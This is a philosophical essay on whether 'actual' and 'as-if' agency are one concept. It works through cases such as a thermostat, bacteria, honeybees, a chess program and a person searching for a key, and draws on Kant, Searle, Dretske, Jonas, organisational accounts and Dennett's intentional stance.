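# Actual and As-If Agency: Can One Concept Cover Both?

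## What it means to have a goal, and to behave as if one had it

In philosophy, an agent is a system whose behaviour one can explain by citing its goal and the information it has. A standard example is a person who crosses the street to buy bread. People are also inclined to explain the behaviour of machines, single cells and insects this way, but philosophers and biologists disagree about whether they have goals or only behave as though they did. An actual agent really has the goals people attribute to it, by whatever standard a given author sets. An as-if agent behaves as an agent with a certain goal would, whether or not it really has that goal.

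### Five cases

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so it is natural to say that it is trying to keep the room at twenty degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports that in 1943 Norbert Wiener and colleagues, who were founding cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, held that goal-directed behaviour in animals and machines meant only "purpose controlled by feed-back". By that standard the thermostat is literally trying, because it compares the temperature with a set point and corrects the difference. Still, a householder chose the twenty degrees, the device would hold the room at five just as steadily, and "trying" ordinarily suggests an effort that a thermostat cannot make.

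Some bacteria swim towards water that is richer in oxygen. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), by the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha, recounts that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr readily called reaching such water the goal of their movement. Nobody set this goal for the bacteria. The sentence "it wants to reach the oxygen" looks true if it means only that a bacterium's movements reliably bring it to oxygen, but false if it means that the bacterium has a desire, since bacteria have no nervous system.

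Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. An evolutionary biologist might well say they do this because they want the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. Okasha, who gives this example, doesn't take that literally, writing that "the bee does not really want anything."

When a chess program attacks a rook, its opponent may say that it is trying to win the rook, or that it wants to win the game. A typical program calculates ahead, scores each position it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best score. So the program contains something that represents better and worse outcomes, which we can't assume of the bee. But a programmer decided what counts as better, and if the sign of the score were reversed, the same program would play to lose.

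Finally, a woman turns out her coat pockets because she wants to find her key. If any sentence about goals is literally true, this one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out the account that most philosophers of action start from, in which a person acts on a goal together with a belief about how to reach it. The woman wants the key and believes it may be in the coat. Okasha mentions one dissenter, the ethologist David McFarland, who argued that human behaviour is not genuinely goal-directed either, and that natural selection has given people the delusion that it is. He seems to have thought so because he saw no way to fit beliefs and desires to the facts of neuroscience. Few have followed him, but his position shows that we also need a standard for calling a goal "actual".

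The five do not quite fit on a single scale with the thermostat at the bottom and the woman at the top. The chess program is far more sophisticated than the bacterium, but its goal came from somebody else, while the bacterium's goal did not. Yet it is doubtful that anything inside the bacterium stands for its goal.

### Goals and functions

The goal of a behaviour is the outcome it tends towards, whether or not it reaches that outcome. A woman can be looking for her key even if it has fallen down a drain, and in Okasha's example, a salmon may be heading for its home stream even though the stream has dried up. So a goal cannot simply be whatever a system ends up bringing about.

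A function is what a trait is for. Any account of functions is supposed to separate them from accidental usefulness (noses hold up glasses, but that is not their function), and most authors also want it to allow for malfunction, as when a heart pumps badly. Philosophers usually meet both requirements by appealing to history, defining a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A rival account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces chiefly to Robert Cummins, defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, regardless of the part's history. Cummins accepted the consequence that a heart too damaged to circulate the blood lacks that function rather than malfunctioning.

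The difference between a goal and a function is clearest in static things such as a stag's antlers. One can ask what the antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Only processes, pieces of behaviour and whole organisms are candidates for having goals. When a piece of behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two are usually the same. For example, attracting mates is both the function and the goal of a bird's dance.

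The goal of a behaviour and its function need not coincide. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. By shining artificial lights on them, an experimenter can establish that they move to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright called this the goal, and said the function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong, since the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators, but he accepts that an animal may steer by something that merely correlates with what selection favoured. He is less impressed by Wright's further suggestion that a function can be a consequence of the goal. If the behaviour produces the goal state and the goal state produces some benefit, then the goal state also raises the animal's fitness, that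 is, its success in surviving and reproducing, and which of these effects we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

Goals and functions also differ in grammar, which matters for the bee. "The goal of the swallow's migration is to reach warmer climes" can be restated without loss as "the swallow's goal is to reach warmer climes". Statements about functions can't always be restated this way, because the function belongs to the trait and there may be no corresponding statement about the animal. Which notion is more basic is disputed. Tugby, in *Teleology*, argues that functions ultimately depend on goals, and that goals are genuine features of the world.

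### Immediate causes and evolutionary history

We can explain why swallows fly south for the winter by the physiological cues that trigger the flight, or by the advantage that migrating gave earlier swallows. In 1961, Mayr called the first kind of cause proximate and the second ultimate. Dresow and Love, in *Teleonomy* (2023), take his point to be that a "why" question can have several correct answers, so that the two explanations do not compete.

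The bee's egg-eating has both an immediate and an evolutionary explanation. The immediate explanation involves hormones. Okasha judges that a bee's nervous system is too simple, and the behaviour too rigid, for beliefs and desires to plausibly explain it at this level. The evolutionary explanation is that eating other workers' eggs leads the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead, and that selection favoured the behaviour for this effect.

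So far, the explanation includes no wants. The biologist introduces one in two steps, first by treating the function of the egg-eating, which is a fact about a trait, as the bee's goal. The biologist then replaces the talk of selection with a verb from psychology, so that "selection favoured egg-eating because it led to the rearing of the queen's offspring" becomes "the bee eats the eggs because it wants the queen's offspring to survive". The new sentence is shorter and easier to reason with, but it appears to describe a present state of one insect, although its support comes from the history of a lineage.

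Talking as if an organism had goals is sometimes harmless. Robert Wilson, reviewing Okasha's earlier book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, discusses a cactus whose spines one can treat as its strategy for surviving among plant-eating animals, and no one would conclude that the cactus makes plans. But female rats kill their malformed young, and a biologist may explain this by saying that the mothers know the young will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them. Some psychologists do credit rats with beliefs and desires, so a reader cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it describes the rat's mind or natural selection. Okasha grants that this way of talking invites confusion, but he defends it because he thinks it adds something. He argues that wants belong to the whole organism, so to speak of them is to assume that the organism's various traits work towards one overall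 goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose.

The woman looking for her key differs from the bee in more than intelligence. "She wants to find her key" gives an immediate cause of what she is doing, at least on the standard theory of action, whereas "the bee wants the queen's offspring to survive" does not give an immediate cause of what the bee is doing. The thermostat and the chess program add a further complication, because their behaviour can be traced back to a designer who really did want something.

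### Kant's "as if" and Pittendrigh's new word

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or process by the end it serves. The word comes from the Greek for "goal" and "account". Dresow and Love point out that writers also use it for the phenomena that seem to call for such explanation, above all goal-directed behaviour. An old worry about teleology is that the end comes last, so it seems unable to cause what comes before it. In the woman's case the worry is easy to answer, because her present wish to find the key causes her behaviour, not the future finding. That answer doesn't work for organisms without wishes, and for many centuries one popular reply was to appeal to the wishes of a Creator.

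In *Critique of Judgment* §§75-77 (1790), Immanuel Kant separated two claims that are easily confused. The first is that organisms could come about only through a cause that acts on intentions. The second is that human minds can make sense of organisms only by thinking of such a cause. Kant accepted the second claim, which is about the people who study organisms, but held that nobody is in a position to assert the first, which is about the organisms themselves. In his terms, purpose in nature is a regulative principle, a rule for conducting inquiry, rather than a constitutive principle, which would describe the object itself.

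Kant's comparison of a tree with a watch suggests why organisms need this treatment when rocks do not. In both, each part seems to be there for the sake of the whole, which makes us think of design. But the leaves and trunk of a tree also produce and sustain one another, which the wheels of a watch never do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains. So the tree resembles a product of design but is plainly a product of nature. Kant thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain how even a blade of grass comes about without appealing to intention. But he added that it would be presumptuous to rule out a hidden mechanism in nature sufficient to produce it.

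Interpreters differ on how large a role Kant leaves for teleology. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)* (2004) calls the assumption of design "a purely heuristic strategy". *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck* (Kreines 2005) gives a more negative reading, on which Kant thinks that we can never legitimately explain a living thing by its purposes. The assumption that nothing in an animal is in vain leads the investigator to study anatomy, in the hope of finding a mechanical explanation that does not refer to purposes.

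If we treat an organism as like an artefact without saying that it is one, we need to explain in what respect they are alike. This difficulty goes well beyond Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises it and records several replies. Hannah Ginsborg replies that we hold the organism to a standard, which it may fail to meet, without supposing that anyone designed it to meet that standard. Claus Beisbart thinks that no standards are needed, because we can see the likeness in the way the parts and the whole produce each other. Whichever is right, the words "as if" settle very little until someone specifies the respect of likeness. Kant's "as if" concerns how an organism came to exist, while the biologist's remark about the bee concerns what the bee is trying to do, and one could accept either without the other.

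Darwin's theory of natural selection, published in 1859, explained adaptation without intentions. But vitalists, who believed that living things contain a special force, kept talking of purpose, as did those who thought that evolution was heading somewhere, and more sober biologists became wary of such talk. Colin Pittendrigh made fun of biologists who would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. In 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomic" for all end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe end-directedness openly without suggesting that the end causes the behaviour that leads to it. Dresow and Love note that Pittendrigh attributed this mistaken view to Aristotle, who never held it.

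Teleonomy is the end-directedness that organisms and their activities have as a result of evolution, without foresight or design. Evolution itself is not teleonomic, because it happens to populations, and populations lack the organisation that Pittendrigh had in mind. The word was popular in the 1960s and 1970s, but its users defined it differently. Mayr restricted it to processes controlled by a program, mainly a genetic one; George Williams used it to name a branch of study; and Jacques Monod used it for the basic "project" of living things, which is to reproduce themselves. Meanwhile, philosophers worked out a form of teleological explanation that needs no backward causes. A trait exists because of what it does, in the sense that selection favoured earlier instances of the trait for doing the same thing. This left less reason to avoid the word "teleology", and Dresow and Love now judge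 teleonomy "an amorphous and arguably unnecessary concept". That may be harsh, but the new word did not settle whether the turtle has a goal in the sense that the woman has one.

### Three things "as if" can mean

Someone who says that a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at twenty degrees may mean that it has no such want, but that pretending it does helps predict what will happen when somebody opens a window. The goal is then a useful fiction. Okasha treats the bee's wants in roughly this way. He calls such talk metaphorical, but thinks it is justified because there is a real pattern behind it: the traits of most organisms do, by and large, serve a single end.

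A more cautious speaker may mean only that the thermostat does what a thing with that want would do, without saying whether it has the want. "As-if agent" is used in this neutral sense, so it also applies to the woman, who behaves as if she wanted to find her key because she does want to find it. Showing that a system is an as-if agent is therefore no evidence that it isn't an actual one.

The remaining possibility is that the observer projects the goal from human psychology onto the thermostat. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers interpreted the movements of animated shapes in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this result as a sign of how pervasive the tendency is. Okasha wonders whether the same tendency lies behind the whole category of goal-directed processes in biology. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's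 change into a frog and an immune system's production of T cells work in quite different ways, and understanding one doesn't help a biologist understand the others. Perhaps all they share is that they remind people of someone pursuing a conscious aim, or of the work of a designer who had one.

This suspicion is about where goal sentences come from, and it does not by itself make any of them false. Someone who saw wants everywhere would still be right about the woman. Unlike a good fiction, a projection need not be useful, and it may lead a scientist astray. Kant fits none of the three descriptions very well. Like a believer in projection, he traced the idea of purpose in organisms to the human mind, but he refused to call it false and did not think people could give it up.

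Authors also mix these readings. Wilson reports that when Okasha considered in his earlier book whether talk of evolved organisms as agents reflects biological facts or human projection, he answered "a bit of both". The facts he had in mind were biological, such as flexible behaviour and adaptation, and usually not psychological. Wilson contrasts this with Carrie Figdor's literalism, which holds that nonhuman systems, including neurons, really have the psychological states scientists ascribe to them, so the "as if" is unnecessary.

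It remains unclear whether "actual" and "as-if" agency are two concepts or two cases of one. An as-if agent might be a different kind of thing that only looks like an actual agent from a distance, as a decoy looks like a duck. Or the two might be varieties of the same kind, like farmyard and wild ducks. Daniel Dennett doubts that there is a sharp line between them. Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel each counted human purposes and the bacterium's swimming as goal-directed in the same sense. Okasha has elsewhere distinguished several concepts of agency.

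## The view that only some systems have goals of their own

If an as-if agent is no more an agent than a decoy duck is a duck, actual agents must have something that as-if agents lack. Some philosophers think this is a mind. Others think it is life, or more exactly the way a living thing keeps itself in existence. Both groups agree that the thermostat has no goal beyond the one its owner gave it and that the woman looking for her key has goals of her own, but they disagree about many of the cases in between.

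### Goals that need a mind

*The intellectual vacuity of attributing "agency" and "purpose" to organisms* (2024), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, limits purpose to conscious thought. On this view, a person who decides to go out for pizza has a purpose, but a bacterium that swims towards light makes "a purely mechanical response". The nerves and muscles that carry the person to the pizzeria presumably work mechanically too, so the difference must lie in something about the decision.

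John Searle thought intentionality separates systems that have goals of their own from those that don't. Intentionality is the philosophers' term for the way thoughts and wants are about something. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he compared a thirsty person, the French sentence "j'ai grand soif", and a lawn that its owner calls thirsty. The person's thirst has intrinsic intentionality, because it would be a desire to drink even if nobody ever described it. The sentence's intentionality is derived, because it is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. Searle called the lawn's intentionality "as-if", by which he meant that the lawn has none and that people call it thirsty figuratively, because of a likeness between dry grass and a thirsty person.

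Derived intentionality is common. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, words, pictures and signposts are about something because of the minds that produce them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* explains that, for Searle, a theory of language is therefore incomplete without a theory of how meaning depends on the mind.

"Derived" and "as-if" are easy to confuse when describing machines. Murphy (2014) quotes a passage in which Searle says that his thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature and that his carburettor "knows" when to enrich the mixture. These are as-if descriptions. But the thermostat also has a derived goal, because the householder who set its dial to twenty intended the room to be at that temperature. Neither the as-if perception nor the derived goal gives the thermostat a goal of its own. The bacterium lacks even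 a derived goal, because nobody gave it one. If Searle is right, "it wants to reach the oxygen" is an as-if description, like calling a lawn thirsty.

Searle's main argument for separating as-if intentionality from actual intentionality was that otherwise everything would have a mind. Water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom and cleverly choosing the easiest route, so if that were enough for a mind, water would have one. This is a good argument against the view that an apt description is enough, but it doesn't explain what a thirsty person has that water lacks. Searle's answer was that brains produce intentional states biologically, that running a program is never sufficient for them, and that a state that could not even in principle become conscious is not really intentional. He left it to neuroscience to discover how brains produce these states. His division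 is therefore firm, but it doesn't include a test for deciding whether a bee, for example, has actual intentionality.

In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), Fred Dretske argues that a system might have thoughts and move without ever acting, because in an action "The thinking must explain the doing." Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates how hard this condition is to meet with the example of someone raising an arm to switch on a computer. If there is a complete neurophysiological explanation of why the arm went up, the person's desire to write a paper seems to add nothing to it. Dretske had made a similar point in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) about a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings may have a meaning, but the note would still have shattered the glass if the word had meant something else.

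Dretske tried to solve this problem by asking why an inner state has the effects it has. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools, closes a circuit and starts the heating. The bend carries information about the temperature, which helps to explain why the strip controls the heating, but only because an engineer knew this and wired the device to use it. In organisms that respond in a fixed, inherited way, natural selection plays the role the engineer plays in the thermostat. Ancestors in which a certain inner state triggered the right movement left more descendants. Dretske thought this explains why such organisms exist today, but not why the state triggers the movement in a particular organism, which depends on the genes it inherited.

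Learning is different. Suppose a bird eats a monarch butterfly, vomits, and from then on avoids butterflies with those markings. Seeing the markings put the bird into a certain inner state before this episode too, but the state did not make it turn away. Now it does, because the state indicated the presence of a monarch and eating the monarch made the bird sick. What the state indicates explains why it has come to control the bird's behaviour, and the explanation lies in the life of this one bird. Dretske holds that this makes the avoidance the bird's own doing.

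A drawback of this account is that whether an animal acts for a reason depends heavily on its history. An exact duplicate of the bird, assembled by accident this morning, would avoid monarchs in the same way but not for a reason. Wholly innate behaviour is never done for a reason, however well it suits the circumstances.

### Goals that need only a living body

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), Hans Jonas argued against the claim of Wiener and his colleagues that machines with feedback have purposes in the same sense as animals. He thought such machines serve purposes without having any of their own. He asked readers to imagine a human pilot steering a torpedo to its target. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is an instrument. He then replaced the pilot with a device that detects the target and corrects the steering. Jonas thought it would be odd if the purpose passed to the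 device or to the torpedo as a whole.

In his view, the torpedo lacks needs. An animal hunts because it will otherwise starve. The torpedo has nothing comparable at stake, and hitting the target is if anything the worse outcome for it, because the impact destroys it. Feedback explains how a system reaches a state, but not why reaching it should matter to the system.

Jonas traced need to metabolism. An organism constantly replaces the matter it is made of, and it lasts only as long as it keeps doing so. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, quote his remark that organisms are things "whose existence is their own achievement". A torpedo can lie in a warehouse for decades and remain a torpedo, but a bacterium soon falls apart once its activity stops for good.

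He based this partly on introspection. He thought that someone who knew only physics would see organisms as passing arrangements of particles, and that people know better because they are alive themselves: "life can only be known by life". Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, find other arguments in his work. One is that natural science gave up purposes as a matter of method, not because it had discovered that there were none. Another is that evolution makes it implausible that only humans have purposes. This makes it likely that human purposes had forerunners, but it doesn't show how far back they go. Someone who ties purpose to consciousness could accept the argument and hold that purposes began with the first conscious animals. Introspection may also be unreliable here, since people see intentions even in moving triangles and could misjudge what they have in common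 with bacteria. The view therefore depends a good deal on whether one can say what is special about organisms without relying on what it is like to be one.

### From self-maintenance to a norm

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio develop what philosophers of biology call the organisational account, which starts from thermodynamics. A living cell is far from equilibrium, so energy and matter must keep flowing through it or it will run down. The cell also needs structures that channel the flow, such as a membrane that holds the reacting substances together and enzymes that speed up some reactions rather than others. Moreno and Mossio call these structures constraints. A constraint shapes a process without being used up by it.

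Constraints wear out too. Enzymes break down and membranes leak, so something has to replace them, and in a cell other constraints do this. Enzymes help to make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. Montévil and Mossio (2015) describe such constraints as mutually dependent, since each depends on others in the set and helps to maintain others. This is called closure. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, conclude that a system with closure determines itself, in the sense that the effects of its activity contribute to the conditions it needs to exist.

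On this view, the norm comes from the cell's dependence on its own activities. If the membrane fails, the enzymes drift apart, nothing rebuilds the membrane, and the cell soon ceases to exist. The cell's activities therefore produce conditions that both it and those activities need in order to exist. This makes some outcomes good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anybody else wants from it. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* quotes a passage in which Moreno and Mossio call the maintenance of the whole organisation the goal, and say of the organisation that "its conditions of existence are the norm of their activity". A leaking membrane is failing to do what it is supposed to do, where "supposed to" refers to what the rest of the cell now depends on, not to a designer's plan or past selection.

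A cell's behaviour comes from the constraints that affect how it deals with its surroundings. The standard example is the flagellum, the whip-like filament with which a bacterium swims. It steers the cell towards food, which supplies what the cell needs to maintain the flagellum. For Moreno and Mossio, agency at its simplest is a self-maintaining system's capacity to regulate its exchanges with the environment to keep itself going.

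Weber and Varela reach a similar position from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Varela and Humberto Maturana developed in the 1970s. They point out that sucrose is food only in relation to something like a bacterium, whose metabolism can use it to continue. By maintaining itself, the bacterium turns a neutral environment into a world in which some things are worth approaching and others worth avoiding. Weber and Varela go further and speak of subjectivity and concern in even the simplest cells, but one can hold that sucrose is good for a bacterium without accepting this. The grass in Searle's lawn has no desire to drink, but it does need water, and on the organisational account it needs water in a way that a car does not need petrol. A car depends on its fuel pump but does not build or repair it; people do, because they want to drive.

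Some things that aren't alive also help maintain themselves, which makes them awkward cases for this view. The heat of a candle flame, for example, melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so the flame contributes to its own conditions of existence. Mossio and Bich count a causal circle of this kind as teleological only if it involves a network of constraints that maintain one another. They think such networks are highly unlikely to exist outside biology, but concede that simpler systems remain controversial. *On the naturalisation of teleology*, a 2022 article, argues that autocatalysis, in which the product of a reaction speeds up that same reaction, meets the defining conditions of autopoiesis yet has no purpose. If one causal circle doesn't generate a norm, it is fair to ask why many interlocking ones should. Mossio and Bich's best answer is probably that a cell has distinct parts that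 can fail to do what the others need, while a flame has no part with a function. This difference is real, but it looks like it could be a matter of degree.

### Purpose as a pattern of what a system would do

Fulda's deeper objection is that Moreno and Mossio describe the wrong relation. That a cell will die without food is a fact about cause and effect. The relation between a goal and its means is different, because the goal and the circumstances together call for a certain response. If the circumstances had called for another response, the system would have produced that one.

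A cheetah chasing a gazelle would turn left if the gazelle jumped left, and would run straight on if the gazelle did. Fulda identifies purposiveness with this capacity to reach an end across varied conditions. It involves persistence, which is holding a course despite disturbances, and plasticity, which is changing course to allow for them. An amoeba hunting smaller organisms shows the same pattern, though it has no legs or brain. More exactly, a state is a system's goal only if the system tends to attain and maintain it robustly and flexibly, drawing on a repertoire of responses according to what its surroundings offer. Observers can discover whether a system has a goal by watching what it does under different conditions, much as they can discover that honey is viscous without knowing anything about its molecules.

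A guided missile shows the same pattern as the cheetah. Fulda accepts that missiles and thermostats are purposive systems, but calls their goals derivative because a designer determined them from outside, and counts only systems with intrinsic goals as agents. It's not obvious that a dynamical account can support this restriction. What the missile would do if its target turned left does not depend on who built it or why, so the difference between derivative and intrinsic goals cannot lie in the pattern alone. Fulda writes that a bacterium's goals are intrinsic because they are immanent in its dealings with its environment, but the missile's homing seems no less immanent in its dealings with the target. One could exclude the missile because it lacks closure, but that is an organisational fact, and Fulda insists that such facts are not part of what agency is. Fulda combines the two accounts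 by using the dynamical one to identify agency and the organisational one to explain how organisms physically achieve it.

### When a goal is derived

A goal can come from somebody else and still be the system's own, so origin alone can't explain why a goal is derived, though it is the easiest explanation to give. Parents put goals into their children, breeders have made herding instinctive in sheepdogs, and a cell that chemists had built from scratch would owe all its behaviour to their design. Few people would conclude that the child's ambitions belong to the parents, or that the artificial cell, like a torpedo, has no need of food.

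A better criterion is whether a system's goals depend on what someone else wants now. Twenty degrees is the right temperature for the thermostat to maintain only as long as someone wants the room at twenty. If the householder comes to prefer eighteen and forgets to turn the dial, holding the room at twenty is correct only in the sense that it follows an old instruction. The sheepdog's need for food doesn't vary with its owner's wishes in this way, even though breeders shaped the dog. The organisational account fits this criterion well because it grounds a cell's norms in what its parts depend on now. Dretske's account fits less neatly because it appeals to history, though to the system's own history of learning rather than its makers' history.

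The criterion doesn't settle whether the chess program has goals of its own. A user may want the program to play badly against a child, but it will still rank winning positions above losing ones until somebody changes the code. Searle would reply that the ranking is only a set of symbols, which mean "better" and "worse" because a programmer interprets them that way. Someone with less demanding standards for representation could regard the ranking as the program's own, whatever its source.

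### The system's organisation and the observer's model

Defenders of a division must also show that the organisation they appeal to belongs to the system, and not just to a description that an observer finds useful. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, approach this by looking for two processes inside the system. The system compresses its detailed physical state into a few variables ("internal coarse-graining"), and those variables then constrain what its parts do ("downward causation"). For instance, a bacterium's biochemical networks condense many molecular events into the level of a signalling protein, which controls the flagella. An observer who describes the bacterium as climbing a sugar gradient in the most efficient way also compresses detail, but not necessarily into the variables that the bacterium uses.

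A Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, fails the test. The angle of its spinning arms constrains the steam valve, but only by direct physical coupling, without compressing any information. Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors connect straight to their motors, can look very purposeful. According to Horibe and Suzuki, they have neither process, and the purpose exists only in the observer's model. Large language models have both processes, but the two authors deny that these models are agents, because engineers shaped their inner organisation to meet an external objective. Horibe and Suzuki count a bacterium as a minimal agent and a human being as a maximal one.

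The case for separating the bacterium from the language model is less secure than the rest. Horibe and Suzuki base it on the idea that living systems reorganise themselves in ways that no fixed "as-if" model captures. For example, the gut bacterium *E. coli* turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between warmth and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response. But this reorganisation took place in a lineage, as it did in the case of the honeybee, and does not show that any single bacterium revised its own behaviour. Horibe and Suzuki also report that the network *E. coli* uses to follow gradients is mathematically equivalent to an observer's optimal model. They say that even a perfect match of this sort would not disqualify the bacterium, because what counts is how the organisation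 arose. Their test is therefore informative about governors and Braitenberg vehicles, but for trained machines they rely on the fact that somebody designed them.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, share the worry that observers can attribute goals too freely. If a system has a goal whenever an observer can identify a state it tends to keep or return to, then a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all have goals. All four show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. They add that closure takes time. Constraints act, decay and need replacement at different speeds, so a cell persists only if current processes secure conditions it will need later.

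López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore separate properties that other authors treat as one. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, and goal-directed if its activity favours its continued viability. To be an agent, it must also adjust its interactions with the environment in anticipation of what may happen. A system could therefore have goals of its own without being an agent in this narrow sense. López-Díaz and Gershenson also do not tie closure to any particular material. A virus on its own does not qualify as an agent, since it depends on a host to regenerate what it needs, but a synthetic, non-living system could qualify if it had the right organisation, norms of viability and anticipation. Their division does not strictly coincide with that between living things and machines, although they know of no present machine that qualifies.

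### The five cases again

The table applies these views to the five cases. Some verdicts follow from a view, though its holders have not stated them.

| System | Searle | Dretske | Moreno and Mossio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Derived goal only | Not its own: the engineer's reasons explain the wiring | No: it does not maintain itself |
| Bacterium seeking oxygen | No goal, only an as-if description | Not its own: the response is inherited | Yes |
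| Honeybee eating eggs | Depends on whether bees have minds | Not its own, if the response is inherited | Doubtful: the behaviour does not maintain the bee |
| Chess program | Derived goal only | Depends on whether it has learned | No: nothing in its own organisation depends on winning |
| Woman looking for her key | Yes | Yes | Yes, but finding a key is not obviously a matter of survival |

People disagree most sharply about the bacterium and the chess program. Those who think that goals require something at stake will favour the bacterium, because its survival depends on what it finds. The program may lose every game and still run just as well, and if users delete it for losing, that reflects the users' purposes. But the program is a better candidate than the bacterium if goals require an inner state that stands for the outcome, because the program compares possible futures.

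On Dretske's account, whether the chess program has goals of its own depends on how it came to play as it does. If a programmer typed in the rule that a rook is worth five pawns, the programmer's knowledge explains why the program values rooks. It is harder to deny goals to a program that has learned from its own games. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that machine-learning systems meet Dretske's criteria because they learn to produce certain outputs in response to certain inputs. But he adds a further requirement and counts only systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents. This training is sensitive to how useful an output was as a means, so a chess program trained this way attacks rooks partly because attacking rooks has helped it to win. Dretske might not have welcomed this application of his account, since in 1985 he had drawn a sharp contrast between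 people and computers.

Programmers decided that winning should count as success, but evolution likewise made vomiting count as failure for the bird, and Dretske still regards the bird's avoidance of monarchs as its own. To object that the program's standard came from programmers, he would need a reason to treat it differently from one that comes from the genes. Searle has such a reason, since he holds that the program has no mind, and so do Moreno and Mossio, who hold that nothing is at stake for it in its games. Neither reason follows from the idea that learning makes behaviour one's own.

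### Behaviour that does not serve survival

Honeybees are a problem for the view that ties goals to life. They maintain themselves, for example by drinking nectar. But workers also eat other workers' eggs, which protects the queen's offspring but does not seem necessary for their own survival. Pacific salmon stop feeding, swim upriver, spawn and die. People go on hunger strike. If goals are whatever an organism needs in order to survive, then egg-eating, the salmon's spawning run and hunger strikes have no goal, which is absurd at least for hunger strikes.

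Fulda also objects that organisms routinely fail to reach their goals yet survive. An animal can try to catch an insect and miss without being harmed. If the norm were simply "do this or cease to exist", every living thing would by definition be meeting it, so no living organism could be functioning badly.

The defenders' reply to this last objection is fairly convincing. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, point out that the parts of an organism depend on the rate at which other parts work, not only on whether they work at all. The rest of the body needs the heart to pump at a certain rate, and a weak heart can fall short of this while its owner is still alive. Similarly, an animal that depends on catching insects often enough can count as having failed when it misses one, even if the miss doesn't kill it.

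The cases of salmon and bees need a different answer. Jonas denied that the point of living is merely to last. In a passage that Weber and Varela quote, he argues that if permanence were what mattered, life should not have started at all, and that the question is instead "duration of what?" On this reading, an organism maintains its identity as a certain kind of living thing, and a salmon that fights its way upriver to spawn maintains its identity as a salmon until it dies. But this claim risks becoming empty. If everything that salmon characteristically do counts as maintaining their identity, no behaviour could show that an organism's goals go beyond self-maintenance.

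Another possibility is that the behaviour helps to maintain a larger system. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011), Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Moreno treat parents and offspring as parts of one organisation that persists through reproduction, so that spawning helps to maintain it. Mossio and Bich concede that some systems above the level of the organism, such as symbioses, could have closure, and one might try to extend this to a bee colony. The egg-eating would then serve a genuine goal, but the goal would belong to the colony, and the worker that eats the eggs would be related to the colony somewhat as a heart is to the animal it keeps alive.

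Neither move helps with the woman and her key. For human behaviour, Barandiaran and Rama propose that habits can maintain themselves much as cells do. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. A single habit is more like a parasite than a self, but a person has a web of habits that support one another. An action can sustain or damage this web even when it makes no difference to bodily survival. If the woman can't find her key, she can't get to work, meet her friend or keep up the life she has built. So her search serves her self-maintaining web of habits rather than her metabolism.

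This accounts for many ordinary goals. It is less persuasive about people who set out to break up their web of habits, for instance by leaving a religious order after a lifetime in it, unless one adds that some deeper part of the web survives. The proposal also loosens the link between goals and life. The habits Barandiaran and Rama describe grow out of a living body and depend on it, but the norms come from how the habits sustain one another. If this is enough to make a person's goals her own, one would need a further argument to show that a similar web of self-sustaining habits could not do the same for a machine without a metabolism.

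## The view that there is no sharp line between real and as-if goals

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that a system has beliefs and desires if one can predict it well by treating it as an agent. On this view, the thermostat and the woman looking for her key both meet the condition, though she meets it to a far greater degree. Dennett denies that there is anything of the kind Searle, Dretske and Jonas each looked for, which a person has and a thermostat lacks.

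### Three ways to predict a system

A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner is taking what Dennett calls the physical stance. The prediction is based on what the thing is made of and how such materials behave. This works for everything in principle, but it is often impractical. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven takes the design stance instead, and expects it to ring at seven because that is what alarm clocks are for. They don't need to know whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance only covers what the clock does when it works properly, so predicting what it does when full of liquid helium requires physics.

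A person playing chess against a computer usually doesn't know the program well enough to take the design stance, but can still take the intentional stance. This means treating the computer as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. For example, the player reasons that the computer won't take a knight because it knows it would then lose a rook. This reasoning seldom identifies a single move, but it narrows the possibilities considerably, since perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering.

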